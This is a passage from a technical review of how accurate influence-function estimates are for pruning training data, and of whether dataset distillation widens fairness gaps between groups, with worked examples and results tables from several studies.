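Influence functions assume that the model is at a minimum of its loss and that the Hessian is invertible, which rules out a loss that is completely flat in some direction. They also assume that an example's effect grows linearly as its weight is cut, because the formula takes the effect of a tiny cut and scales it up to a full deletion. To predict the effect of deleting many examples at once, the formula adds up the effects of single deletions, which assumes that the combined effect equals their sum.

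### Two records that hide each other

The last assumption can fail badly even in a very simple model. Suppose a lending model has a weight θ for the job title "carer", a job held mostly by women. Only two training records contain the title. They are almost identical, and both are rejections, which pull θ towards −1, while a small penalty on large weights pulls it towards 0:

loss = (θ + 1)²/2 + (θ + 1)²/2 + 0.1 · θ²/2

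The minimum is at θ = −0.952, so the model marks carers down heavily.

| Records deleted | Estimated change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Either one | +0.023 | +0.043 |
| Both | +0.045 | +0.952 |

When either record is removed, the other keeps θ at −0.909, so each looks harmless alone. Removing both returns θ to 0 and eliminates the penalty for being a carer. The estimate for the pair is too small by a factor of 21, and someone who deletes only the highest-scoring records would probably keep both.

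Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, give a formula for this case. If a linear classifier loses m copies of one example, a more accurate estimate, which recalculates the Hessian without them, is

influence / (1 − m · h)

where h measures how much of the curvature in the example's direction comes from one copy. Here h is 1/2.1 = 0.476, so with m = 2 the divisor is 0.048, which gives the factor of 21. The error is large when few other examples constrain the model in the same direction.

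Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, divide each example's influence by 1 − h before adding the influences together. This helps most when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. On five datasets, the rescaled estimates came close to the results of retraining, while ordinary influence usually underestimated them. But rescaling doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. It gives exactly +0.043 for one carer record and only +0.087 for both, because its theory assumes different examples barely overlap in their effects.

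### Removing whole groups

Koh and colleagues found that estimates for real groups were better than this example suggests. They tried to make the estimates fail by building 1,700 groups from each of five datasets. Each group held between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and its members might share a feature value, lie close together or all strongly influence the same test example. They then retrained a logistic regression without each group in turn. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, which is 1 when both put the groups in the same order, was between 0.89 and 0.99.

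The predicted effects of removing a group of training examples were usually too small, sometimes by a lot. When the removal lowered the loss on a test example, which is the case that matters most when deleting harmful data, the predictions could also be too large, perhaps because a loss can't fall below zero.

A correct ranking is enough to decide which group to examine first, but some methods also rely on the size of the effect. Li and Liu's linear program cuts weights until the predicted fairness gap is zero. If the true effects are 1.5 times the predicted ones, a gap of 0.10 becomes a gap of 0.05 in the other direction. Tuning on validation data, which they also do, is therefore important.

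Koh and colleagues could not explain the high correlations between predicted and actual effects. Their theory allows the two to have opposite signs, and they built artificial data where this happens. Their experiments cover only linear models.

Adding up effects can also hide a conflict within a group. If half of a group's members widen a fairness gap and the other half narrow it by the same amount, the estimated total is zero, although deleting only the first half would help. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measure this variation as the spread of the members' influence scores. They deleted random groups from the training data of a logistic regression and two neural networks. In all three, the estimate tended to be less accurate for groups whose scores were more spread out.

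They then split each group into two clusters and weighted each cluster's contribution separately. In one group of handwritten digits, the clusters had opposite effects on several classes. A single new weight for the whole group had already improved the estimates, and separate cluster weights improved them further. R², the share of variation in the actual effects that the estimates explain, rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for the logistic regression and from 0.965 to 0.975 for the larger network. R² would probably be lower in actual pruning, which selects examples because they have extreme scores, whereas these groups were random. Choi and colleagues also compared their estimates with a modified form of retraining that keeps the new model close to the old one, which probably raised R² too.

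### Deep networks

That modified retraining comes from a dispute over whether influence functions work at all for deep networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image, deleted each in turn and continued training from the existing weights. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects for the test image with the highest loss and for one with median loss.

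| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were good for the smallest network and poor for the largest. Their quality also varied across test images, with correlations ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 for a small network on MNIST.

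On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But these results are little evidence about influence functions, because the measurements were so noisy. Training for two more epochs without deleting anything changed the loss on one of the images by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million. Basu and colleagues suggest deleting groups of photographs instead.

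Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. Three of them account for most of it:

- Retraining from new random weights can lead to a different minimum, while the estimate describes a small move from the current one.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant to its diagonal (damping), which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.
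- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also shows the effect of training for longer.

The other two, the straight-line approximation and errors in inverting the Hessian, were much smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the model that results from removing an example while penalising changes to the other predictions and to the parameters. The next table shows the rank correlation of influence estimates with three measured effects on MNIST.

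| Network | Training from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each correlation comes from about 20 deletions, so values within 0.4 of zero could be chance, but the estimates clearly track the PBRF better than they track retraining. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, rather than being fragile, and that the estimates are good enough for finding mislabelled examples.

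The reply from Bae and colleagues is less reassuring for pruning, where someone deletes examples and then trains a new model from scratch. In the table, the effect of retraining from scratch has the weakest relationship to the influence estimates. The reply is a better fit for Fair-IJ, which adjusts an existing model. Bae and colleagues also found that the error from the linear approximation rises sharply as more examples are removed.

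Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, blame the validation procedure. They repeated one of Basu and colleagues' experiments 50 times on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and found that neither a network's width nor its depth significantly affected the accuracy of the influence estimates. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too got a significant correlation only for a small network. In that network, the loss jumped during retraining, a sign that the model had left its original minimum. So retraining may be a poor way to check the estimated effect of a single deletion, but this does not show that the estimates for large networks are right.

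Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that the random seed alone can change an example's influence significantly. Averaging over many networks, as D3M does, reduces this variation.

### Language models

The effect of deleting a single example is even harder to test in large language models, so Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, deleted every sentence containing a particular grammatical pattern. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of four patterns, they compared a model trained with those sentences to one trained without them, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. Sentences with the pattern should have the most influence on the first model's answers to those questions.

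For the largest of these models, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right pattern when the question was about phrases like "there are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, while a simple keyword search got 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves, such as Paris and France. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed and models that are small by current standards. They cite a test by Ruis and colleagues (2025) on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

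Evidence from practical uses is mixed. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that using influence estimates to filter out noisy examples improved reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. According to *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), results have varied across studies of influence functions in language models, and the estimates depend on which layers are used.

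### Searching for label changes by retraining

For small models, retraining can replace the estimate. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for a few training labels that would change the prediction for one person if reversed. They rank the labels in two ways, by their effect in a linear regression and by how similarly the network responds to the training example and to the person. Then they reverse the top-ranked labels, retrain and check the prediction.

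On German Credit, an exhaustive search showed that reversing a single label could change the outcome for 38 of 182 people. The method found all 38, compared with 17 for random choice and 15 for choosing the most similar training records. On Adult, it changed the outcome for 44 of 200 people by reversing at most 28 of 27,132 labels, while the other two methods each changed it for 15. Kim and colleagues fixed the random seed, so some of these predictions may have been unstable enough for almost any disturbance to change them.

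The paper calls influence functions less effective, but reports no success rates for them because computing them took too long. On Student, a dataset of school records, four versions needed between about one hour and 70 hours per person. The network has only about 2,300 parameters, and an ordinary computer can invert a Hessian of that size in seconds, so these times may be due more to the software than to the method. Retraining took about 0.3 seconds, so training without each of the 389 records in turn would take about two minutes and require no approximation.

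### Small validation sets and competing measures

Even a perfect influence estimate describes only how training examples affect results for the people in the validation set. Suppose that set has 100 people from each of two groups, and a model's true accuracy is 80% for both. The measured gap has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. With thousands of training examples available, a method can probably find deletions that close the measured gap. These deletions fit the model's mistakes on these 200 people and may open a real gap for everyone else.

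Choosing the number of deletions on the same set makes this worse. A safer procedure uses data from different people for each step: ranking the examples, deciding how many to delete and measuring the result. This split affects small groups most, because a group with 150 labelled members has only 50 for each step.

Reducing one fairness gap can also widen another. Suppose again that 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women repay their loans, and that a model predicts this perfectly. To accept 35% of each group, the model must reject five men who would repay and accept five women who would not. The demographic parity difference falls from 10 points to 0, but the equalized-odds difference rises from 0 to 12.5 points, because the model now accepts 87.5% of the men who would repay and all of the women who would.

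Koh and colleagues saw similar trade-offs in real data, where some crowdworkers' sentences improved a model on certain genres of text and made it worse on others. IFFair improved several fairness measures at once, so such trade-offs are not inevitable. Checking for them takes little computation, because only the gradient ∇M in the influence formula differs between measures.

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, show that whoever computes the attributions can also manipulate them.

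### Retraining with a random control

The decisive test is to train a new model without the selected examples and compare it with models trained after deleting the same number at random. The random control matters because removing any examples can change a model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses this design for GPT-2. It ranks blocks of training text by their total influence on 50 validation blocks, deletes between 50 and 300 of them and retrains the model. For the control, it shuffles the training blocks with each random seed and deletes the same number from the start of the shuffled list. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for fairness when they pruned the Adult dataset.

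One training run per method is rarely enough to compare two methods. If worst-group accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 10 points, and 20 runs per method give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 4.5 points. Both methods also need testing on people whose data was not used to choose which examples to delete.

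If group labels are available, a second control can show where a gain comes from. It deletes the same number of examples from each class and group as the influence method did, but picks them at random. If this works equally well, the new group proportions explain the whole improvement.

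## Does dataset distillation amplify bias?

Unlike pruning, distillation replaces all the real examples with synthetic ones, so a small group can disappear without anyone deleting it. In most image experiments, models trained on distilled data treat groups less equally than models trained on the full data. This pattern did not hold for text classifiers or for one dataset of faces.

### From the two-level problem to matching

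The two-level problem asks for the synthetic set that gives a model the lowest loss on the real data after the model has trained on that set. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Supervised Dataset Distillation for Text Classification*, solve it almost literally. They choose the model's starting weights θ₀ in advance and look for

(x̃, ỹ, η̃) = argmin ℓ(x, y, θ₀ − η̃ ∇ℓ(x̃, ỹ, θ₀))

Here x and y are the real examples and labels, x̃ and ỹ are the synthetic ones, and η̃ is the size of the training step. The expression in the second half represents one training step on the synthetic examples. The outer loss ℓ measures how well the resulting model does on real data. Gradient descent adjusts the synthetic examples, their labels and the step size to lower that loss. In practice, Han and colleagues take ten such steps in sequence and repeat the sequence three times.

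On a dataset of biographies, distillation took 3,453 seconds, while an ordinary training run took 96 seconds. Training on the synthetic set took 2 seconds, so distillation saves time only if someone trains at least 37 models.

Most image methods avoid the inner training run by matching a signal that real and synthetic images produce in the same network. Moslemi and colleagues write these methods in a common form:

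L(T, S) = Σ D(Φ_T,y, Φ_S,y), summing over the classes y

Φ_T,y is the average signal from the real images of class y, Φ_S,y is the average from the synthetic ones, and D is a distance.

Gradient matching (DC) uses the gradient of the loss as its signal. If real and synthetic images change a network's weights in the same way throughout training, networks trained on each set should end up similar. DSA is DC with random alterations applied to the images.

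Distribution matching (DM) uses average features and needs no trained network:

1. Give a network random weights.
2. Feed it real and synthetic images of one class, and average the feature vectors of each set.
3. Change the pixels of the synthetic images to reduce the squared distance between the two averages.
4. Repeat with the other classes and with new random weights.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* that ten iterations on coloured digits take about 1 second with DM and 55 seconds with DSA, which has to differentiate through a gradient.

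Matching training trajectories (MTT) compares the weights themselves. It first trains "expert" networks on the real data and saves their weights θ* along the way. A student network then starts from the expert's weights at time t and takes N steps on the synthetic data, ending at θ̂. The loss compares its position with the expert's position M steps after t:

L = ‖θ̂_(t+N) − θ\*_(t+M)‖² / ‖θ\*_t − θ\*_(t+M)‖²

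If a single weight moves from 0 to 10 in the expert and from 0 to 8 in the student, the loss is 2²/10² = 0.04.

### Why small groups lose

Suppose a class contains several groups, with π_a the share of group a and Φ_a its average signal. The average for the whole class is then Σ π_a Φ_a, which weights each group by its size. If D is half the squared distance, its gradient with respect to the synthetic average is

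Φ_S − Σ π_a Φ_a

Each step of gradient descent therefore moves the synthetic average towards the size-weighted average, and the loss is lowest when the two are equal. At that point, the mismatch for group a is

Δ_a = Φ_a − Σ π_b Φ_b = Σ π_b (Φ_a − Φ_b), where the last sum runs over the other groups b

If two groups have average signals of 0 and 1 and occur in proportions of 90:10, the target is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the mismatch is 0.1 for the large group and 0.9 for the small one. With proportions of 60:40, the mismatches would be 0.4 and 0.6. If the small group's signal were 3 instead of 1, the 90:10 mismatches would triple to 0.3 and 2.7. A group's mismatch therefore grows as the group becomes rarer or its signal moves further from the others. Distance can matter even when all groups are the same size. Three equal groups at 0, 0 and 1 have a target of 0.33, which is twice as far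 from the third group as from the other two.

This derivation explains why a distilled set inherits an imbalance, but it doesn't show that the set must be worse than the original. In the 90:10 example, nine synthetic images at 0 and one at 1 would match the target perfectly and keep the original proportions. Ten images at 0.1 would also match it perfectly, but would include no example of the small group. In their summary for the ICML website, Moslemi and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound on the fairness gap, but the bound they derive applies to the mismatch Δ_a. They connect the two only through an intuitive argument that a larger mismatch leads to more errors.

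When a model keeps getting rare examples wrong in ordinary training, their large errors give them more weight in later steps. DM lacks this corrective because it counts every image equally and its random networks make no meaningful errors to correct. Gradient matching should fall in between, because examples with large errors also have large gradients and so count for more in the average.

The starting images make little difference. In *FairDD*, Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2024) started DM from equal numbers of real images from each group instead of a random selection. On CIFAR10-S, where the spurious feature is whether an image is grey or in colour, the equalized-odds difference at 50 images per class was 76.2 points from a balanced start and 75.1 from a random one.

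### Text classifiers keep about the same bias

Han and colleagues tested two text datasets. MOJI contains tweets with positive or negative sentiment, written in African American or Standard American English. BIOS contains biographies of men and women in 28 occupations. There were ten synthetic examples per class. They were vectors like those a pretrained language model produces from a document, so people couldn't read them. The fairness gap is the difference in recall between groups, in percentage points.

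| Dataset | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, distilled | Gap, full data | Gap, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOJI | 72.3 | 71.3 | 38.8 | 37.6 |
| BIOS | 82.3 | 79.7 | 14.9 | 13.3 |

The distilled sets preserved about 97% of the gap on MOJI and 89% on BIOS. The small improvement on MOJI means little because the distilled result had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over five runs. Smaller synthetic sets were generally fairer, but on BIOS they were also much less accurate.

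The method may explain why the bias didn't grow. Han and colleagues minimise the loss on the real examples directly, so mistakes on a small group raise the loss that the synthetic set is optimised to reduce. They also train the final model from the same starting weights they used for distillation, which makes it easier for the synthetic set to reproduce the original model's behaviour. People who share a distilled dataset usually can't count on others using the same starting weights.

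### Colours and backgrounds compared with corruption

Cui and colleagues measured bias as lost accuracy. They distilled an unbiased dataset and a biased version of it, trained a model on each distilled set, and compared the two models' accuracy on unbiased test images. In the biased versions, 95% of the images in each class shared a misleading feature: a colour for digits, a background for clothes (such as bamboo forests for T-shirts), and a corruption such as noise or blur for CIFAR-10 images.

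Ordinary training on the biased digits lost about 4 points of accuracy, while DSA, DM and MTT each lost more than 50 with ten images per class. The table shows accuracy (%) for models trained on small sets from the biased data, with DM trained on unbiased data for comparison.

| Dataset and images per class | Random real images | DM | DSA | MTT | DM, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 10 | 17.4 | 19.6 | 27.3 | 47.7 | 95.6 |
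| Coloured digits, 50 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 68.5 | 33.9 | 97.2 |
| Clothes on backgrounds, 10 | 44.6 | 42.0 | 52.8 | 45.2 | 83.1 |
| Clothes on backgrounds, 50 | 41.2 | 44.6 | 59.3 | 62.3 | 86.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 10 | 26.4 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 39.0 | 49.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 50 | 34.2 | 38.7 | 35.6 | 39.5 | 60.2 |

The unbiased figures for clothes seem to come from the original Fashion-MNIST, which has plain backgrounds, so busier pictures may explain some of the drop there. That explanation doesn't apply to the collapse on digits. With ten images per class, DM produced no digits in an unusual colour, although 5% of the real digits had one.

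Cui and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that networks learn colour easily, so it is an efficient feature to put into a few images. The second is that ten images are too few to represent a 5% minority in proportion. Among ten real digits picked at random from one class, the chance that none has an unusual colour is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Random real images did about as badly as DM on the coloured digits, so most of DM's loss could be due to the size of the set alone. With 50 images, DSA did far better than both DM and random selection, which fits the idea that gradient matching gives more weight to examples with large errors.

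Corruption, by contrast, reduced accuracy more in ordinary training than in training on distilled data, and Cui and colleagues conclude that distillation suppresses this kind of bias. They suggest that distillation blends many images, so their noise cancels out. Averaging 100 images with independent noise does reduce the noise to a tenth, while a red tint in 95 of the 100 images keeps 95% of its strength. But the corruptions also include changes in brightness and contrast, which would not cancel this way.

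The measure itself may also contribute. With ten images per class, DM reaches only 49.5% accuracy on unbiased CIFAR-10. Guessing gives 10%, so DM's accuracy can fall by less than 40 points before it reaches chance. A network trained on all the images starts higher and can fall further, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies less on the corruption.

### Seven image datasets

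Moslemi and colleagues directly measured the equalized-odds difference for DC, DM, CAFE (which matches features from several network layers) and IDC (a variant of gradient matching) on seven datasets. The table shows results for DM on five of them, in percentage points, with accuracy (%) in brackets.

| Dataset | Full data | DM, 10 images per class | DM, 50 | DM, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 10.3 (97.7) | 100 (20.3) | 100 (48.8) | 100 (70.3) |
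| Clothes on coloured backgrounds | 90.6 (77.8) | 100 (22.1) | 100 (36.7) | 100 (46.2) |
| CIFAR10-S | 49.0 (69.7) | 56.3 (37.2) | 73.2 (45.3) | 82.9 (45.4) |
| UTKFace (age, by race) | 43.6 (83.3) | 54.2 (66.8) | 53.5 (72.3) | 48.8 (72.9) |
| BFFHQ (age, by sex) | 64.0 (72.7) | 44.8 (65.1) | 60.3 (62.9) | 63.5 (65.8) |

On CIFAR10-S with 50 images per class, DM widens the gap from 49.0 to 73.2 points. This is strong evidence of amplification on that dataset, because the test set has 1,000 images of each class in each group and the result varied by only about 2 points between runs. The problem also carries over to other types of network. When Moslemi and colleagues distilled CIFAR10-S with one type and trained three others on the result, each had a gap of between 62 and 74 points.

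On the coloured datasets, the largest gap reaches its maximum, so it can't show improvement. Accuracy on digits with coloured backgrounds rises from 20.3% to 70.3% as the synthetic set grows, but the gap stays at 100 points because the model still gets every example wrong for at least one combination of digit and colour.

The paper states that distillation amplifies any bias present in the original data. In its main table, 71 of the 84 results for unmodified distillation (seven datasets, four methods and three sizes) show a larger gap than the full data. Of the 13 exceptions, 11 are on BFFHQ, where only CAFE with 100 images per class has a larger gap, at 65.3 points. BFFHQ has 250 test images for each combination of age and sex, so differences of a few points could be noise, but several of the decreases are much larger. With ten images per class, for instance, the gap is 48.8 points with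 DC and 37.2 with CAFE.

One explanation is that BFFHQ is already so biased that distillation can add little. Nearly every training image fits the link between age and sex, and a model trained on all of them has a gap of 64 points. Models trained on distilled faces are also less accurate, and a model that has learned little about faces may be worse both at judging age and at using sex as a cue. In the extreme case, IDC with 100 images per class has a gap of only 7.1 points, but its accuracy is 51.1%, and guessing gives 50%.

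Low accuracy may also explain why MTT's gap was smaller than with the full data in two cases. With ten images per class, the gap was 33.0 points on BFFHQ and 39.4 on CIFAR10-S. The CIFAR10-S model was right only 26.4% of the time.

### Larger synthetic sets can have larger gaps

Moslemi and colleagues also write that amplification intensifies with fewer images per class. This is true on UTKFace, where all four methods have smaller gaps with 100 images per class than with ten. But on CIFAR10-S, all four have larger gaps with 100 images, as do DC, DM and CAFE on BFFHQ. A separate test with very small sets extends the pattern for DM.

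| Images per class | CIFAR10-S gap | CIFAR10-S accuracy | BFFHQ gap | BFFHQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 | 24.4 | 27.6 | 61.3 |
| 3 | 47.6 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 60.9 |
| 5 | 51.0 | 34.0 | 43.2 | 62.4 |
| 10 | 56.3 | 37.2 | 44.8 | 65.1 |
| 50 | 73.2 | 45.3 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
| 100 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 63.5 | 65.8 |

With one image per class, DM gives a smaller gap than the full data on both datasets, partly because low accuracy limits how large the gap can be. If a model is right 24.4% of the time over two equally large groups, the gap between them can average at most 48.8 points across the classes, which happens when the model gets every image in one group wrong.

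This limit can't explain the whole increase, because on CIFAR10-S the gap grows by almost 10 points between 50 and 100 images while accuracy hardly changes. The extra images may mostly add detail about the large group in each class and the colour cue, so accuracy gains for that group offset losses for the other.

The gap can't keep growing as the synthetic set gets larger, because a set that reproduced every real image would give the same 49-point gap as the full data, and 100 images per class is only 2% of CIFAR-10. The gap probably grows while the added images capture common patterns and shrinks once they also capture rare ones. The gap on UTKFace may already be past its peak at ten images per class, but no experiment here tests a single dataset over a wide enough range of sizes to show both stages.

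### Varying imbalance and separation

Moslemi and colleagues tested the derivation on CIFAR10-S, with 50 images per class, by varying the share of each class that belongs to its larger group. The table shows the equalized-odds difference.

| Share of the larger group | Full data | DC | DM | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14.1 | 32.2 | 27.1 | 34.5 |
| 70% | 26.3 | 57.3 | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| 80% | 42.7 | 70.4 | 61.9 | 70.6 |
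| 85% | 52.6 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 73.1 |

Even a mild 60:40 imbalance roughly doubles the gap. But the increase down each column is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. In the derivation, the difference between the two groups' mismatches grows by a factor of 3.5 between 60% and 85%. The gap for DM grows by a factor of 2.9, and the gap for the full data, where no matching takes place, grows by a factor of 3.7. (The full-data gap of 52.6 at 85% is also larger than the 49.0 in the main experiment, where the share was 90%, so the two setups probably differ in some other way.)

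They then kept the larger group at 80% and made the groups look increasingly different by distorting the images of one group.

| Distortion (each level adds to the last) | Full data | DC | DM | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour channels swapped | 27.3 | 30.9 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Diagonal line | 39.5 | 50.7 | 62.2 | 53.8 |
| Noise and a second line | 54.9 | 56.8 | 72.4 | 56.5 |
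| Rotation, inverted colours and more noise | 59.0 | 61.4 | 74.9 | 57.4 |

With no distortion, the groups are identical, so the gap must be zero even if their sizes differ. As the distortion increases, the gaps grow, but the extra gap from distillation doesn't keep growing. At the two strongest levels, DC and IDC are within 3 points of the full data. The extra gap shrinks when the images include noise, which would fit Cui and colleagues' finding about corruption. However, accuracy on the full data also falls by almost 14 points at that level, so the task is also harder.

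A further test avoids this problem by adding a constant colour shift to the smaller group, which leaves the objects easy to recognise. As the shift grew fourfold, the gap for the full data stayed between 50.6 and 52.2 points, and accuracy stayed near 72%. With DM and ten images per class, the gap rose from 61.0 to 68.2 points. This is the best evidence that separation between groups makes distillation less fair, though the rise is modest and comes from one method on one dataset.

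Distillation can widen a gap even when the groups are the same size. Zhou and colleagues cut the four combinations of sex and "attractive" label in CelebA to equal size before distilling. Training on the full balanced set gave a gap of 3.7 points, while training on ten DM-distilled images per class gave 14.3. The derivation gives two equal groups the same mismatch, so it can't explain this increase. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to information lost in distillation. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 63.3%, and the lost information may have mattered more for one sex than the other.

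### Comparing distilled sets with random subsets

Comparing distilled data with the full data mixes the effect of distillation with the effect of having very few images. Zhou and colleagues also trained on random real images, which helps separate the two. The table shows the equalized-odds difference with 50 images per class.

| Dataset | Full data | Random real images | DM | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
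| CIFAR10-S | 49.7 | 57.1 | 75.1 | 71.5 |
| CelebA ("attractive", by sex) | 24.9 | 22.9 | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| UTKFace | 39.0 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 38.4 |
| BFFHQ | 66.4 | 37.1 | 60.9 | 59.2 |

On CIFAR10-S, choosing 50 random images per class widens the gap by 7 points, and using DM instead adds another 18. Distillation therefore seems to widen the gap more than the smaller dataset size alone would. On BFFHQ, DM and DC have smaller gaps than the full data but much larger ones than random images, so comparing them only with the full data would hide this effect. However, models trained on the random subsets are less accurate (56.0% on CelebA, compared with 64.6% for DM), so some of their apparent fairness may come from learning less.

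Results for the same method can also differ greatly between studies. For IDC on BFFHQ with 50 images per class, Zhou and colleagues found a gap of 70.6 points, larger than with the full data, and Moslemi and colleagues found one of 35.8 points.

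## How can a distilled dataset be made fairer?

Ordinary distillation fits the synthetic images of a class to an average that weights each group by its size, so the most direct fix is to change the weights. A method can weight every group equally if group labels are available, or give more weight to unusual images without labels.

### Weighting images by how unusual they are

In a class where 95% of the digits are red, a network that has learned to notice colour places the red ones close together. Cui and colleagues therefore give an image less weight the more neighbours it has:

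1. Train an auxiliary network with a loss that exaggerates easy patterns, so that its embeddings e(x) mostly reflect the misleading feature.
2. Estimate the density around each image, f(x) = (1/n) Σ K(‖e(x) − e(x_i)‖), where K is a bell curve and the sum runs over the n images in the batch.
3. Turn 1/f(x) into weights that sum to 1.
4. Distil as usual, but match the weighted average of the real images' signals.

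Suppose 95 red digits form one tight cluster and 5 blue digits form another, far away. The density f around a red digit is 19 times the density around a blue one. If weights are proportional to 1/f, each blue digit gets 19 times the weight of a red one, and each colour gets half of the total. Balancing the colours using group labels would give the same split. In practice, Cui and colleagues compute the weights with a softmax, whose temperature controls how strongly they favour isolated images.

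On the coloured digits with 5% exceptions and 50 images per class, the weights raise accuracy on unbiased test images from 23.8% to 91.5% for DM and from 68.5% to 94.0% for DSA. For comparison, distilling unbiased digits with DM gives 97.2%. With only 1% exceptions, the weights raise DM's accuracy from 22.6% to 75.4%. The gains with DM are smaller for clothes on backgrounds (44.6% to 65.0%) and very small for the faces in BFFHQ (63.9% to 65.6%, with standard deviations of about one point).

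The method works only if the auxiliary network detects the misleading feature, and colour is easy to detect. Density is also an imperfect measure of group size. A small group whose members look alike can get low weights, while a blurred or mislabelled image can get a high one.

### Giving every group the same weight

FairDD, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses group labels to match the synthetic images of a class to each group separately:

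L = Σ D(Φ_a, Φ_S), summing over the groups a in each class and over the classes

As before, Φ_a is the average signal of group a, and Φ_S is the average signal of the synthetic images. Group sizes no longer appear in the formula.

Moslemi and colleagues propose COBRA, which first computes one centre for each class and then matches the synthetic images to it:

m = argmin over m of Σ d(Φ_a, m), then L = Σ D(m, Φ_S), summing over the classes

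The centre, or barycenter, is the point with the smallest total distance d to the groups. The main version of COBRA uses squared distance, so the centre is the unweighted average of the group averages. If 90% of the data is in a group at 0 and 10% is in a group at 1, this moves the target from 0.1 to 0.5.

COBRA comes with a theorem about the group that fits the target worst. Let v be the ordinary size-weighted target and Φ_b the group furthest from COBRA's centre m. If

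(Φ_b − m) · (v − m) ≤ 0

then the largest mismatch with m is no greater than the largest mismatch with v. The condition says that the step from m to v must not point towards the furthest group. The proof expands a square:

‖Φ_b − v‖² = ‖Φ_b − m‖² + ‖v − m‖² − 2(Φ_b − m) · (v − m)

When the condition holds, the last two terms cannot reduce the mismatch, so group b is at least as far from v as it is from m.

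The condition always holds with two groups, because both are equally far from m and v lies on the side of one of them, but it can fail with three. Suppose the groups are at 0, 0 and 1, with shares of 25%, 25% and 50%. The ordinary target is 0.5, so the worst mismatch is 0.5. COBRA's centre is 0.33, which is 0.67 away from the third group. COBRA therefore increases the worst mismatch when the outlying group is also large. The theorem covers only signals and does not limit the fairness gap of a trained model.

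Moslemi and colleagues tested the theorem on CIFAR10-S and BFFHQ, which both have two groups, so the condition was certain to hold. On CIFAR10-S, where the split is 90:10, the worst squared mismatch is (0.9/0.5)² = 3.24 times as large for the ordinary target as for COBRA's if both are measured in the same network. The reported ratios vary from 1.5 to 13.7 because each measurement comes from a network trained on a different distilled set. The test therefore mixes the effect of the target with that of the network.

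### Results on CIFAR10-S, UTKFace and BFFHQ

The table shows the equalized-odds difference in percentage points for DM with and without the two methods. Accuracy (%) is in brackets. The FairDD results come from two papers.

| Dataset and images per class | DM | FairDD (COBRA paper) | FairDD (own paper) | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-S, 10 | 56.3 (37.2) | 25.6 (43.9) | 31.8 | 20.2 (44.5) |
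| CIFAR10-S, 50 | 73.2 (45.3) | 25.4 (57.7) | 18.3 | 16.7 (57.9) |
| CIFAR10-S, 100 | 82.9 (45.4) | 25.2 (61.2) | 14.8 | 9.4 (62.4) |
| UTKFace, 10 | 54.2 (66.8) | 40.2 (67.5) | 37.4 | 38.3 (70.7) |
| UTKFace, 50 | 53.5 (72.3) | 38.8 (74.2) | 23.6 | 35.0 (74.8) |
| UTKFace, 100 | 48.8 (72.9) | 31.0 (76.0) | 27.2 | 32.3 (75.9) |
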